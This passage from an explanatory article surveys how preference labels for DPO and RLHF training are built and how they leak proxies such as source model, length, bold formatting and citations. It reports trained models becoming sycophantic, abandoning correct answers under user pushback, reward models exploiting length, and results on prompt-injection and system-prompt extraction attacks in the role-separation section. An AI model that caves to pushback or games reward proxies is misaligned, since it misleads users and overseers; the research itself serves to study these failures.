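In one respect, this is a better basis for labels than the presence of a document, because the trained model can find everything it needs for the chosen answer in its own prompt. The DPO prompts in the Wikipedia experiment contained only the question. But the rule alone could mark many wrong answers as chosen, since the model scored only 37 on reasoning and 30 on memory when it read ordinary text. Liang and colleagues, who call the preference signal "inherently clean", removed examples that the model had answered incorrectly from text, so the choice of pairs depended on correctness as well as format. Another filter, for near-identical or degenerate responses,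 made little difference (57.2 with it, 57.0 without). They attribute this to the reliability of the text-over-image preference, but the result is weak evidence for that if they had already removed the wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned to read images better. Severe changes to fonts, colours and spacing lowered the DPO-trained model's score by 2.6 points, compared with 14.9 for the original model. But some of the gain probably came from practice on the tasks. DPO closed about 91% of the gap between images and text on VTCBench, which resembled the training data. On LongBench, which resembled it less, DPO closed only about a fifth of the gap, raising the score from 34.6 to 38.0, compared with 51.8 for text. On VTCBench's reasoning tasks, the trained model reading images also scored higher than the original model reading text, which better image reading alone would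 not explain.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted models to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicts facts they learned in training. They took true facts about well-known people and places, wrote passages about them and changed the key details. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American citizen and Željko Komšić as the American president. When the question is who the head of state of Moore's country is, the reasoning in the chosen answer leads to Komšić and the reasoning in the rejected answer leads to Charles III.

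In every training pair, the passage is false, the chosen answer agrees with the passage, and the rejected answer gives the real fact. If the model knows that fact, "contradict what you remember" fits the labels as well as "follow the passage" does. The loss can fall simply because the remembered answer becomes less likely.

The results show that the models learned more than just to contradict what they remembered. After training, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer to 74.3% of simple questions, up from 24.0%, and it could hardly have matched the passage's false answers so often without reading the passage. But it could have learned a mixture of following the passage and contradicting its memory, such as looking in the passage for an answer that differs from the remembered one. This would do harm in ordinary use, where a retrieved passage often confirms what the model already knows.

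The main tests cannot detect a habit of contradicting memory, because they also used altered facts. Bi and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without any passage, and scores changed by little more than two points. This makes a general habit unlikely, but a habit that appears only when there is a passage is still possible. The researchers note that they had not extensively validated the method in ordinary retrieval.

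A better test pairs the same question with different passages. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one, PFaithBench, built partly from the Context-DPO data. For each of 791 questions, it has the original passage, the altered passage and a version of each without the key information. The two rules predict different behaviour across these four passages.

| Passage | Follow the passage | Contradict what you remember |
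|---|---|---|
| Original, with the true answer | Gives the true answer | Gives some other answer |
| Altered, with a false answer | Gives the false answer | Gives a false answer |
| Either one, with the answer removed | Declines to answer | Avoids the true answer but may guess |

The first and third rows distinguish the rules, but Context-DPO's training pairs cover only the second row. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 existing models, none of them trained with Context-DPO, so Context-DPO's performance on this test is unknown. The method has to correct behavior like that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 84.5% of questions correctly from the original passages but only 29.6% from the altered ones. That model also gave an answer to nearly half the questions when the passage lacked the key information.

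Zhang and colleagues also showed how easily training data can confound context with another property. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering when the passage contained enough evidence and for declining when it did not. In one version, all passages with enough evidence came with multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages, and all other passages came with single-hop questions. Another version reversed this pairing, and a third included both kinds of passage for every question. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

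| Training data | Multi-hop: answers without evidence | Multi-hop: declines despite evidence | Single-hop: answers without evidence | Single-hop: declines despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Evidence only for multi-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Evidence only for single-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

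The rewards correctly reflected whether the evidence was there, but the model learned to answer one kind of question and decline the other, because the kind of question predicted the reward just as well. Pairing the passages largely removed the problem. The Context-DPO data have a similar gap, since they never include a passage that agrees with the model's memory.

### When training ignores the image

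Even training on judged labels that depend on the context does not guarantee that a model will use it. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on 10,000 preference pairs whose labels depended on both the image and the question. They then trained it again on the same pairs without the images. The second model did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a test of whether answers describe things that are not in the image.

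The result suggests that any gain from DPO came from the text. It does not prove that the labels ignored the images, because the model may not learn to use the images when the text already predicts most labels. A partial-input test could measure how well the text predicts them. Ordinary DPO had also raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little gain to lose by removing the images.

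The repair, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image changes. The model learns to score the same response higher with the original image than with a cropped version, so it cannot use the response's style to predict the label. mDPO also adds a term that stops chosen responses from becoming less likely. With both additions, Bunny scored 2.96, compared with 2.36 without the image pairs. The biggest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 under ordinary DPO to 4.17.

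A rule assigns these labels too, and a crop may leave the relevant object in view. When an unrelated image replaced the crop, the overall score was 2.81, and on another benchmark the share of responses with invented objects rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to identify. A model can presumably reject a picture of a beach without checking any details of an answer about a kitchen.

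*CHiP* (2025) adds preferences about images to those about responses, and reports closer agreement between images and text. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) instead removes the image, generates an answer from the question alone and uses it as an extra rejected response, on the assumption that this blind answer is worse. This again labels a response by the context it was written from, here to stop models from ignoring the image, and it fails whenever a blind guess happens to be right. According to *DA-DPO* (2026), preference training with images remains prone to overfitting, especially on imbalanced data.

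*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), whose labels reverse those of Context-DPO, provides the most direct warning. In each of its 1,834 pairs, an image of a passage supports a false answer, the chosen response gives the true answer, and the rejected response follows the image. These labels fit both "prefer the truth" and "distrust images". After DPO, the model followed misleading images less often. When the test supplied evidence as both text and an image, training reduced the model's reliance on the image in one input order but strengthened its reliance on the text in the other. The model became less inclined to follow images but no better at weighing the two sources.

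### System text and user text

Instruction tuning can produce the same confusion without any preference pairs. Many chat assistants receive a system text from the developer and a separate text from the user. In some applications, the assistant should treat the user's text only as material to work on. If the developer's instruction is to extract verbs and the user writes "Repeat: Access granted", the assistant should list the verbs in the user's text.

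Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples of this behaviour. The examples contained no attacks, so the model could not succeed by memorizing what attacks look like. After training, it resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%. But when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, its outputs stayed largely the same. It had learned which types of task to carry out, whichever role they came from. When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of a different set of attacks, which tried to extract the system text, up from 33%.

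The retrained model relied on position instead. In its training data, the instruction to follow had always come first. Its accuracy on a simplified attack fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the main instruction. The researchers got a similar effect by changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, which shows that distance from the start mattered even when the words stayed the same.

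Adding examples with filler text before the instruction reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues expect such fixes to keep exposing new shortcuts. They instead strengthened the real signal by leaving a large gap in the position numbers between the system and user texts. On the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to attempts to take over the assistant rose only from 33% to 37%.

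### When context is a sound basis for labels

Labelling by context works best when the context supplies something the model could not have guessed. Suppose patients ask for the clinic's emergency number, and the model gives it correctly 95% of the time with the leaflet and 5% without it. If errors are independent, the label is right in about 90% of pairs and reversed in only 0.25%. For common medical advice, the model might be correct 95% of the time with the leaflet and 92% without it. Then only the chosen answer is correct in 7.6% of pairs, and only the rejected one is correct in 4.6%. In almost all the other pairs, both answers are correct, so the label rewards the style of an answer written from a leaflet.

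But even the labels about the emergency number can teach the wrong lesson if the training prompt omits the leaflet. The model may memorize that number, but for another clinic it has nothing to copy from, and training has still rewarded it for stating a number confidently. If the prompt includes the leaflet, the model can learn to copy the number from it, but whether it does depends on the other pairs. If every answer with a specific number is chosen, a reward model can learn to prefer specific numbers without using the leaflet. It has to use the leaflet if the pairs include the same number as correct for one leaflet and wrong for another.

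## Labels set by which model or person wrote the response

The clinic's builder could also make pairs by using two models instead of changing what one model reads. A large commercial model and a small model on the clinic's own computer both answer each patient question, and the builder marks the large model's answer as chosen. Most of these labels will be right because the large model makes fewer mistakes, but some will be wrong. The answers in every pair will also differ in how the two models tend to write.

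Intel's Orca pairs are a public example. According to *More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected ones. In 2023 Intel used the pairs to tune *neural-chat-7b-v3*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO. The model card, hosted under the account INC4AI, gives an average of 57.3 on seven benchmarks, up from 50.3 for the underlying Mistral model, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 18.1 to 1.2. Intel had also instruction-tuned the model on other data, so these figures do not show what the pairs contributed.

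### What the labels reward

Suppose one model, C, wrote every chosen response and another, R, wrote every rejected one. Let $p_C(y \mid x)$ and $p_R(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that they write $y$ in answer to $x$. Predicting the label of a pair then means working out who wrote which response. The odds that C wrote $y_1$ and R wrote $y_2$, rather than the other way round, are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)\,p_R(y_2 \mid x)}{p_R(y_1 \mid x)\,p_C(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

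In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of these odds equals the difference between the two scores. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the best-fitting score is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain how a model can pick up an unwanted trait from the models that wrote its training data.

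The formula does not include the intended criterion, so correctness raises the score only because C is correct more often than R. Any other habit more common in C raises it in the same way. Suppose the clinic's large model gives a supported answer 90% of the time and the small model 60%. A supported answer then scores 1.79 more than an unsupported one. If the large model opens 80% of its answers with a summary in bold and the small model only 10%, a summary adds 3.58 to the score. Assuming the two features are independent, the best-fitting reward model ranks an unsupported answer with a summary above a supported answer without one.

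Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature of this kind predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of C's responses and $p_r$ of R's, and one guesses whenever both responses have it or both lack it, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

For the clinic, that gives 85% for the summary and 65% for support. Averaging across topics can also hide the problem. If the large model used more headings than the small one on medical questions and fewer on questions about appointments, headings would look harmless overall. A model trained on the labels could still learn to favor headings on one topic and avoid them on the other, because it can tell the topic from the prompt.

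Curci and colleagues also measured how visible such habits are in answers to school mathematics problems. They trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text, but not on length. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models, and 100% of the time for another pair, which they had picked as an extreme case.

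Because the labels record a difference between two models, DPO can push the tuned model beyond both of them. With unlimited data and exact fitting, its solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)\big)^{1/\beta}$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Real training stops well short of that, but the effect can still be large. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two. Afterwards it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. The number hardly changed (6.1) when both responses had three headings, and it fell to 1.1 when they reversed the labels.

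### Copying the stronger model

Before preference pairs became common, many developers trained a small model to imitate a stronger one's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved the small model's style, persona and adherence to instructions much more than its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the gap. If style transfers more easily than accuracy, training on labels that record only who wrote each response may teach a model mostly style.

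Later results are more favorable to imitation when the teacher is strong enough. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate answers from Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes. Its average score over 11 benchmarks, which include knowledge, mathematics and coding, rose only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu, and stronger Qwen models produced larger gains. This qualifies the 2023 finding but doesn't overturn it, because the average also includes instruction following, which earlier work had already shown that imitation improves.

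In another experiment, Geng and colleagues kept only the responses in a public preference dataset that came from models weaker than the Llama models they were training. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

### Two small models and a better student

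Geng and colleagues used this difference to label preference pairs without comparing the responses. They took about 265,000 prompts from the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and had Qwen 2.5 3B write the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the starting model's average benchmark score from 57.2 to 63.4, just above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs. Much larger models had written responses for the original pairs, and GPT-4o had judged them. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers. Without that benchmark, the gain is 4.4 points and the two datasets still give about the same average.

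The researchers built 21 datasets, one for every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student improved more when the gap between the two models' average grades was wider, but the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points.

The student got worse after training on two datasets, one that preferred the 72B model's responses over the 32B model's and one that preferred them over the 14B model's. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the student would write, but they did not test this.

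The size rule, which prefers the larger model's response, agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of the pairs from the best dataset. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the rule, so using the rule instead of a judge made little difference here. GPT-4o's labels did not remove the proxy, because they also favoured the larger model in most pairs.

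The recipe's theoretical support comes from a proof about a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the truth, with 1 meaning perfectly. Training on the better teacher's answers over the worse one's initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, s,$$

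where $s$ measures how far the teachers' difference, apart from its useful part, points the same way as the student's existing errors. The teachers can both be worse than the student. If their errors point in random directions in a space with many dimensions, $s$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

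The assumption of random directions is the weak point for language models. Two models from the same family can differ in the same way on thousands of prompts, and that difference may be related to the student's faults.

Developers have since used the recipe for Olmo 3, a major open model. Blank and colleagues describe its preference data as 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response is preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the rule-assigned and judged pairs improved different abilities, and combining them worked best overall.

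### A trait that neither response shows

The same data made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of that increase, whereas training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone raised the rate to 35%.

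Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. They then trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is consistent with the formula above, but larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so a gap in size or ability may explain part of the pattern.

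Reading the pairs would not have exposed the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting the assistant on a fact, and the assistant didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a detection method made little difference. The information seems to lie in small differences spread over a great many responses, which are much harder to notice than a phrase like "our leaflet advises". Training only to imitate the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that learn from both preferred and dispreferred responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

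### Safety when outside answers beat the model's own

Wang and colleagues tested seven ways of building preference pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same 10,000 safety prompts for all seven and trained with DPO. GPT-4o graded the trained models' responses to 100 prompts designed to bypass their safety training. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst possible grade, averaged over the six models, along with the lowest and highest percentages for individual models.

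| Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Average failure rate (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response from a human-labelled dataset | The model's own | Rule | 57 | 31–69 |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | Rule | 54 | 30–66 |
| A larger open model | The model's own | Rule | 55 | 33–69 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28 | 3–45 |
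| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 22 | 4–39 |
| Human-labelled dataset | Human-labelled dataset | People | 26 | 4–41 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | Reward model | 14 | 1–29 |

The choice of method hardly affected the models' general ability. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general-purpose prompts, each model's average score on five standard tests varied by at most two points between methods.

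The safety results depend on more than who wrote the chosen response. The first row and the human-labelled row use the same chosen responses, which other language models wrote and people selected. Replacing the original rejected responses with the trained model's own raised the average failure rate from 26% to 57%. The three rule-assigned datasets also do worst on a cruder measure, which counts responses without standard refusal phrases. But on that measure the eleven-model pool has the best average, at 36%, compared with 54% for the model's own responses. The evidence against the three direct pairings is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model learns safety best from its own answers.

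Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned superficial differences between the sources. Training loss dropped suddenly on the GPT-4o pairs, as mentioned earlier, but fell gradually when both responses came from the model itself. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's own pairs overlapped.

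They then compared the classifier's loss with the failure rate across models and datasets. Failures were most common when the classifier separated the responses very easily. They were least common at moderate separability and rose again when the responses were hard to tell apart, perhaps because the safety signal was too weak. This is a correlation, and the datasets also differed in how they got their labels. A classifier could also perfectly separate a clear refusal from a dangerous answer, and that would be the difference developers want, so high separability is not a fault in itself.

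The researchers also did not find which superficial feature was responsible. The failure rate was 51% when human-chosen responses were paired with the model's own. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt.

### Do the results conflict?

On general benchmarks, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports gains from strong-over-weak pairs, and *More is Less* finds little difference between any of the methods. These results are compatible. The two papers overlap more on safety than their conclusions suggest, because *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also includes safety tests. The table shows its results for Tülu, where higher scores are better in every column.

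| Preference data | General average | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting attempts to get round safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs (judged) | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The dataset with the largest general gain also caused the largest loss of resistance. Judged labels led to a similar loss, so strong-over-weak labelling cannot be the only cause. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all the datasets shared. For Qwen 3B over 1.5B, they suggest another possible cause, which is that the 3B model resists less well than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so the rule favours the worse model on this point. This resembles the sycophancy result, but it does not explain the Llama row, where the larger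 model resists better (80.5 against 74.4) and the student still lost eight points.

Geng and colleagues took both responses from outside models in one family, whereas the worst datasets in *More is Less* always rejected the trained model's own response. If the model and GPT-4o both refuse a dangerous request in different words, the rule marks the model's own refusal as rejected, and DPO then makes that refusal less likely. This would explain why the same human-chosen responses worked so much worse when paired with the model's own answers, but it is conjecture. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the rejected response was already safe, or how often the chosen one was safer.

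The quality gap cannot settle why the models failed either. Geng and colleagues measured general quality, which may be a poor guide to safety, and Wang and colleagues did not measure a comparable gap. The data in *More is Less* support the claim that those three ways of building pairs gave worse safety than the alternatives, and that the two sides were very easy to tell apart in the GPT-4o case. It is plausible but unproven that the models failed because they learned to tell the sources apart. A direct test would keep the GPT-4o and self-written responses and let a reward model assign the labels. Wang and colleagues describe such a version, but their full safety results do not include it.

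Results conflict more sharply on general performance. Geng and colleagues tuned OLMo-2-7B-SFT on paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it scored 55.0, against 54.8 with its original, judged preference data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version on several datasets, each built from a different pair of models. These datasets lowered its mean score on four benchmarks by 0.1 points on average, while the original judged data raised it by 4.8. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B also did worse than the judged data when used to train six other models. The two studies trained different models and used different generators and benchmarks, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

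Curci and colleagues attribute their result to the habits of the two generators. Length alone cannot explain it, because their OLMo 2 pairs did poorly even though the chosen response was longer in slightly less than half of cases. They considered it impractical to remove the stylistic differences from such a varied dataset and retrain, so they instead drew responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores without using a judge. Three of the four students did better than with the average single pair, in one case gaining 2.0 points instead of 0.8, but all four still did clearly worse than with the judged data. More varied sources therefore seem to help, but this could be because they weaken the trace or because they supply better examples.

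### Judged labels can follow the source too

A dataset can have this problem even when people compare every pair. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between AI-generated videos. They predicted each label using only the names of the two video generators, picking the generator that had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. The table compares this method with VideoReward, a leading reward model that takes the videos as input.

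| Collection | Generators | Accuracy from generator names (%) | VideoReward's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 |

Some reward models do better than VideoReward. The best one beat predictions based on generator names by nearly seven points on GenAI-Bench and by a tenth of a point on VideoGen-RewardBench, but none came close to those predictions on VBench-2.0.

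The human labels may still be correct. A better generator usually makes the better video, so knowing which generator made each video helps predict the label even when raters judge carefully. But a reward model could score well on these collections by recognizing the generators, without learning to judge motion or whether a video matches its prompt. The usual loser won in roughly one pair in four, and those pairs are more informative because choosing by generator gives the wrong answer.

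## Labels that follow length, layout and citations

The clinic's builder could also ignore where the answers came from and mark the longer one as chosen. A model can learn this proxy from the response alone, where length is visible, as are bullet points, bold text and citations. These features are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the name of a source model. For example, an answer that lists the warning signs of an infected wound is longer than one that leaves them out, and often better.

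### Rules that count words and numbers

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues wrote short programs that each label a pair of responses by one simple feature. One program favours the longer response and another the response with more numbers. Others favour text that is harder to read, less varied in vocabulary or more positive in tone. A program gives no label when the two responses are too similar on its feature. A statistical model then weights and combines the programs' labels to give each pair a final label and a level of confidence.

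The table gives the percentage of original labels that two of these rules matched, leaving out abstentions.

| Dataset | Who judged the pairs | Longer response | More numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| UltraFeedback, first version | GPT-4 | 57.0 | 61.4 |
| UltraFeedback, second version | GPT-4 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 70.0 | 63.5 |

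Both UltraFeedback versions start from the same GPT-4 ratings. The first uses GPT-4's overall score, while the second averages its ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, then pairs the best response with another chosen at random. The length rule matched ten percentage points more of the labels in the second version, so how ratings are turned into pairs can affect how closely labels follow length.

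Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained reward models on a small set of original labels plus varying numbers of rule-assigned ones. The extra labels helped most where original ones were scarce. With 989 original pairs from MT-Bench, adding 16,522 rule-labelled pairs raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 71.2 to 78.2, although the test set had only 386 pairs and the scores fluctuated a lot. With 2,419 original pairs from the first UltraFeedback version, adding the 1,890 most confident rule-assigned labels raised the score from 61.3 to 63.4, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3. On HH-RLHF, rule-assigned labels brought no gain once the reward model had 7,236 original ones, which is unsurprising because the combined rules matched only 53% of the labels there.

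These scores measure agreement with held-out original labels. If the original judges favoured long responses for no good reason, a reward model that copies them will score higher without getting better at recognizing good answers. This probably doesn't fully explain the MT-Bench result, because the combined rules matched only about 68% of the training labels, well below the reward model's 78.2%. The rules can also fail on easy cases. When a user in HH-RLHF asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the human rater preferred "1867" and the combined rules preferred "What year?".

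### How much of RLHF's gain was length

Judged labels can follow length too. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets: human-labelled answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers labelled by upvotes (Stack), and helpfulness pairs generated from opposite instructions (RLCD). For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning, so 50% means no improvement.

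| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after tuning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at matched length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
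| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To compare answers of similar length, Singhal and colleagues sorted them into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after tuning within each band. On WebGPT, almost the whole gain disappeared. More of the gain remained on Stack, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

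The WebGPT labels favoured the longer response only slightly, yet the reward model's scores rose strongly with length. The reward models had also learned features other than length, since they matched 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the test labels on the three datasets, more than always choosing the longer response would have matched. But when Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs, they found that the reward models' most confident predictions mostly followed length, including most of their confident mistakes. Length was easy for the reward models to learn, and reinforcement learning then exploited their reliance on it.

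The length-only reward did not involve a reward model at all. It was highest when an answer reached a target length $L$ and fell off on either side:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Models tuned on length alone won about as often as those tuned with a learned reward. The judges were language models that simulate human raters, and they may favour long answers themselves, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-tuned model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, whereas the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. RLCD showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, the length-tuned models wrote longer answers on both datasets but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the models to become more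 descriptive instead of repeating themselves. The length-tuned models may therefore have really improved, but only matching a formula that ignores what an answer says is still a poor result for the learned reward models.

These were small models from 2023, but training on judged labels can still lengthen answers. In the strong-over-weak experiments described earlier, Geng and colleagues found that models trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than models trained on labels from the size rule.

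### A strong taste for bold text from a few hundred pairs

Layout is easier to isolate than length because one can remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed one feature at a time, such as bold text or lists, from responses that contained it, which gave 200 pairs per feature. A judge unaffected by the feature would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time.

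They then tested how little biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They removed every pair with bold text or lists from a set of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a small number in which the formatted version of a response was chosen over the plain one.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold text (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
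| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs at most. So few are enough partly because, after the filtering, only the added pairs contained the format, and the formatted response was preferred in all of them. The two responses in each pair were otherwise the same, so a reward model could fit these labels only by learning to favor the format. In an ordinary dataset, some formatted responses lose, which weakens this preference. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a reward model adopts a format preference when nothing in the data contradicts it, which may well happen with rare features such as emojis.

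A Llama model used more bold text and lists after DPO on responses that these reward models had ranked, even with the reward model that had seen no biased pairs. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring fresh responses during training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

### What raters reward without being asked

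In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Before rating, participants said how much they cared about seven attributes, including factuality, helpfulness and safety, but they were not asked about length.

Length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features of the text, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Similarity in meaning between the response and the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.14 points lower. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the length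 effect was smaller, at 1.84 points.

Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, but perceived factuality had almost no association with the density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of factual content. A rater may therefore sincerely report choosing the more factual answer and still produce a label that follows length.

Some of this preference is probably reasonable. The median response had only 57 words, and an extra sentence in so short an answer often adds something useful, so the length effect might be smaller for today's longer answers. Length also mattered more when the prompt was long and less among people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, which makes sense. Automatic coding of written comments detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though it missed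 most of the requests a human coder found.

### Citations as a stand-in for support

If the clinic asks for answers that its leaflets support, a citation is a plausible but unreliable sign of that support. An answer can cite a leaflet and still misstate its advice, as the seven-day answer about the dressing did.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. It fitted a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for features of the answers. For about 800 conversations, it also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) ran a similar analysis on more than 20,000 votes that researchers cast on answers to questions about scientific literature. A positive coefficient in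 the table means that voters tended to prefer answers with more of that feature.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | (included above) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

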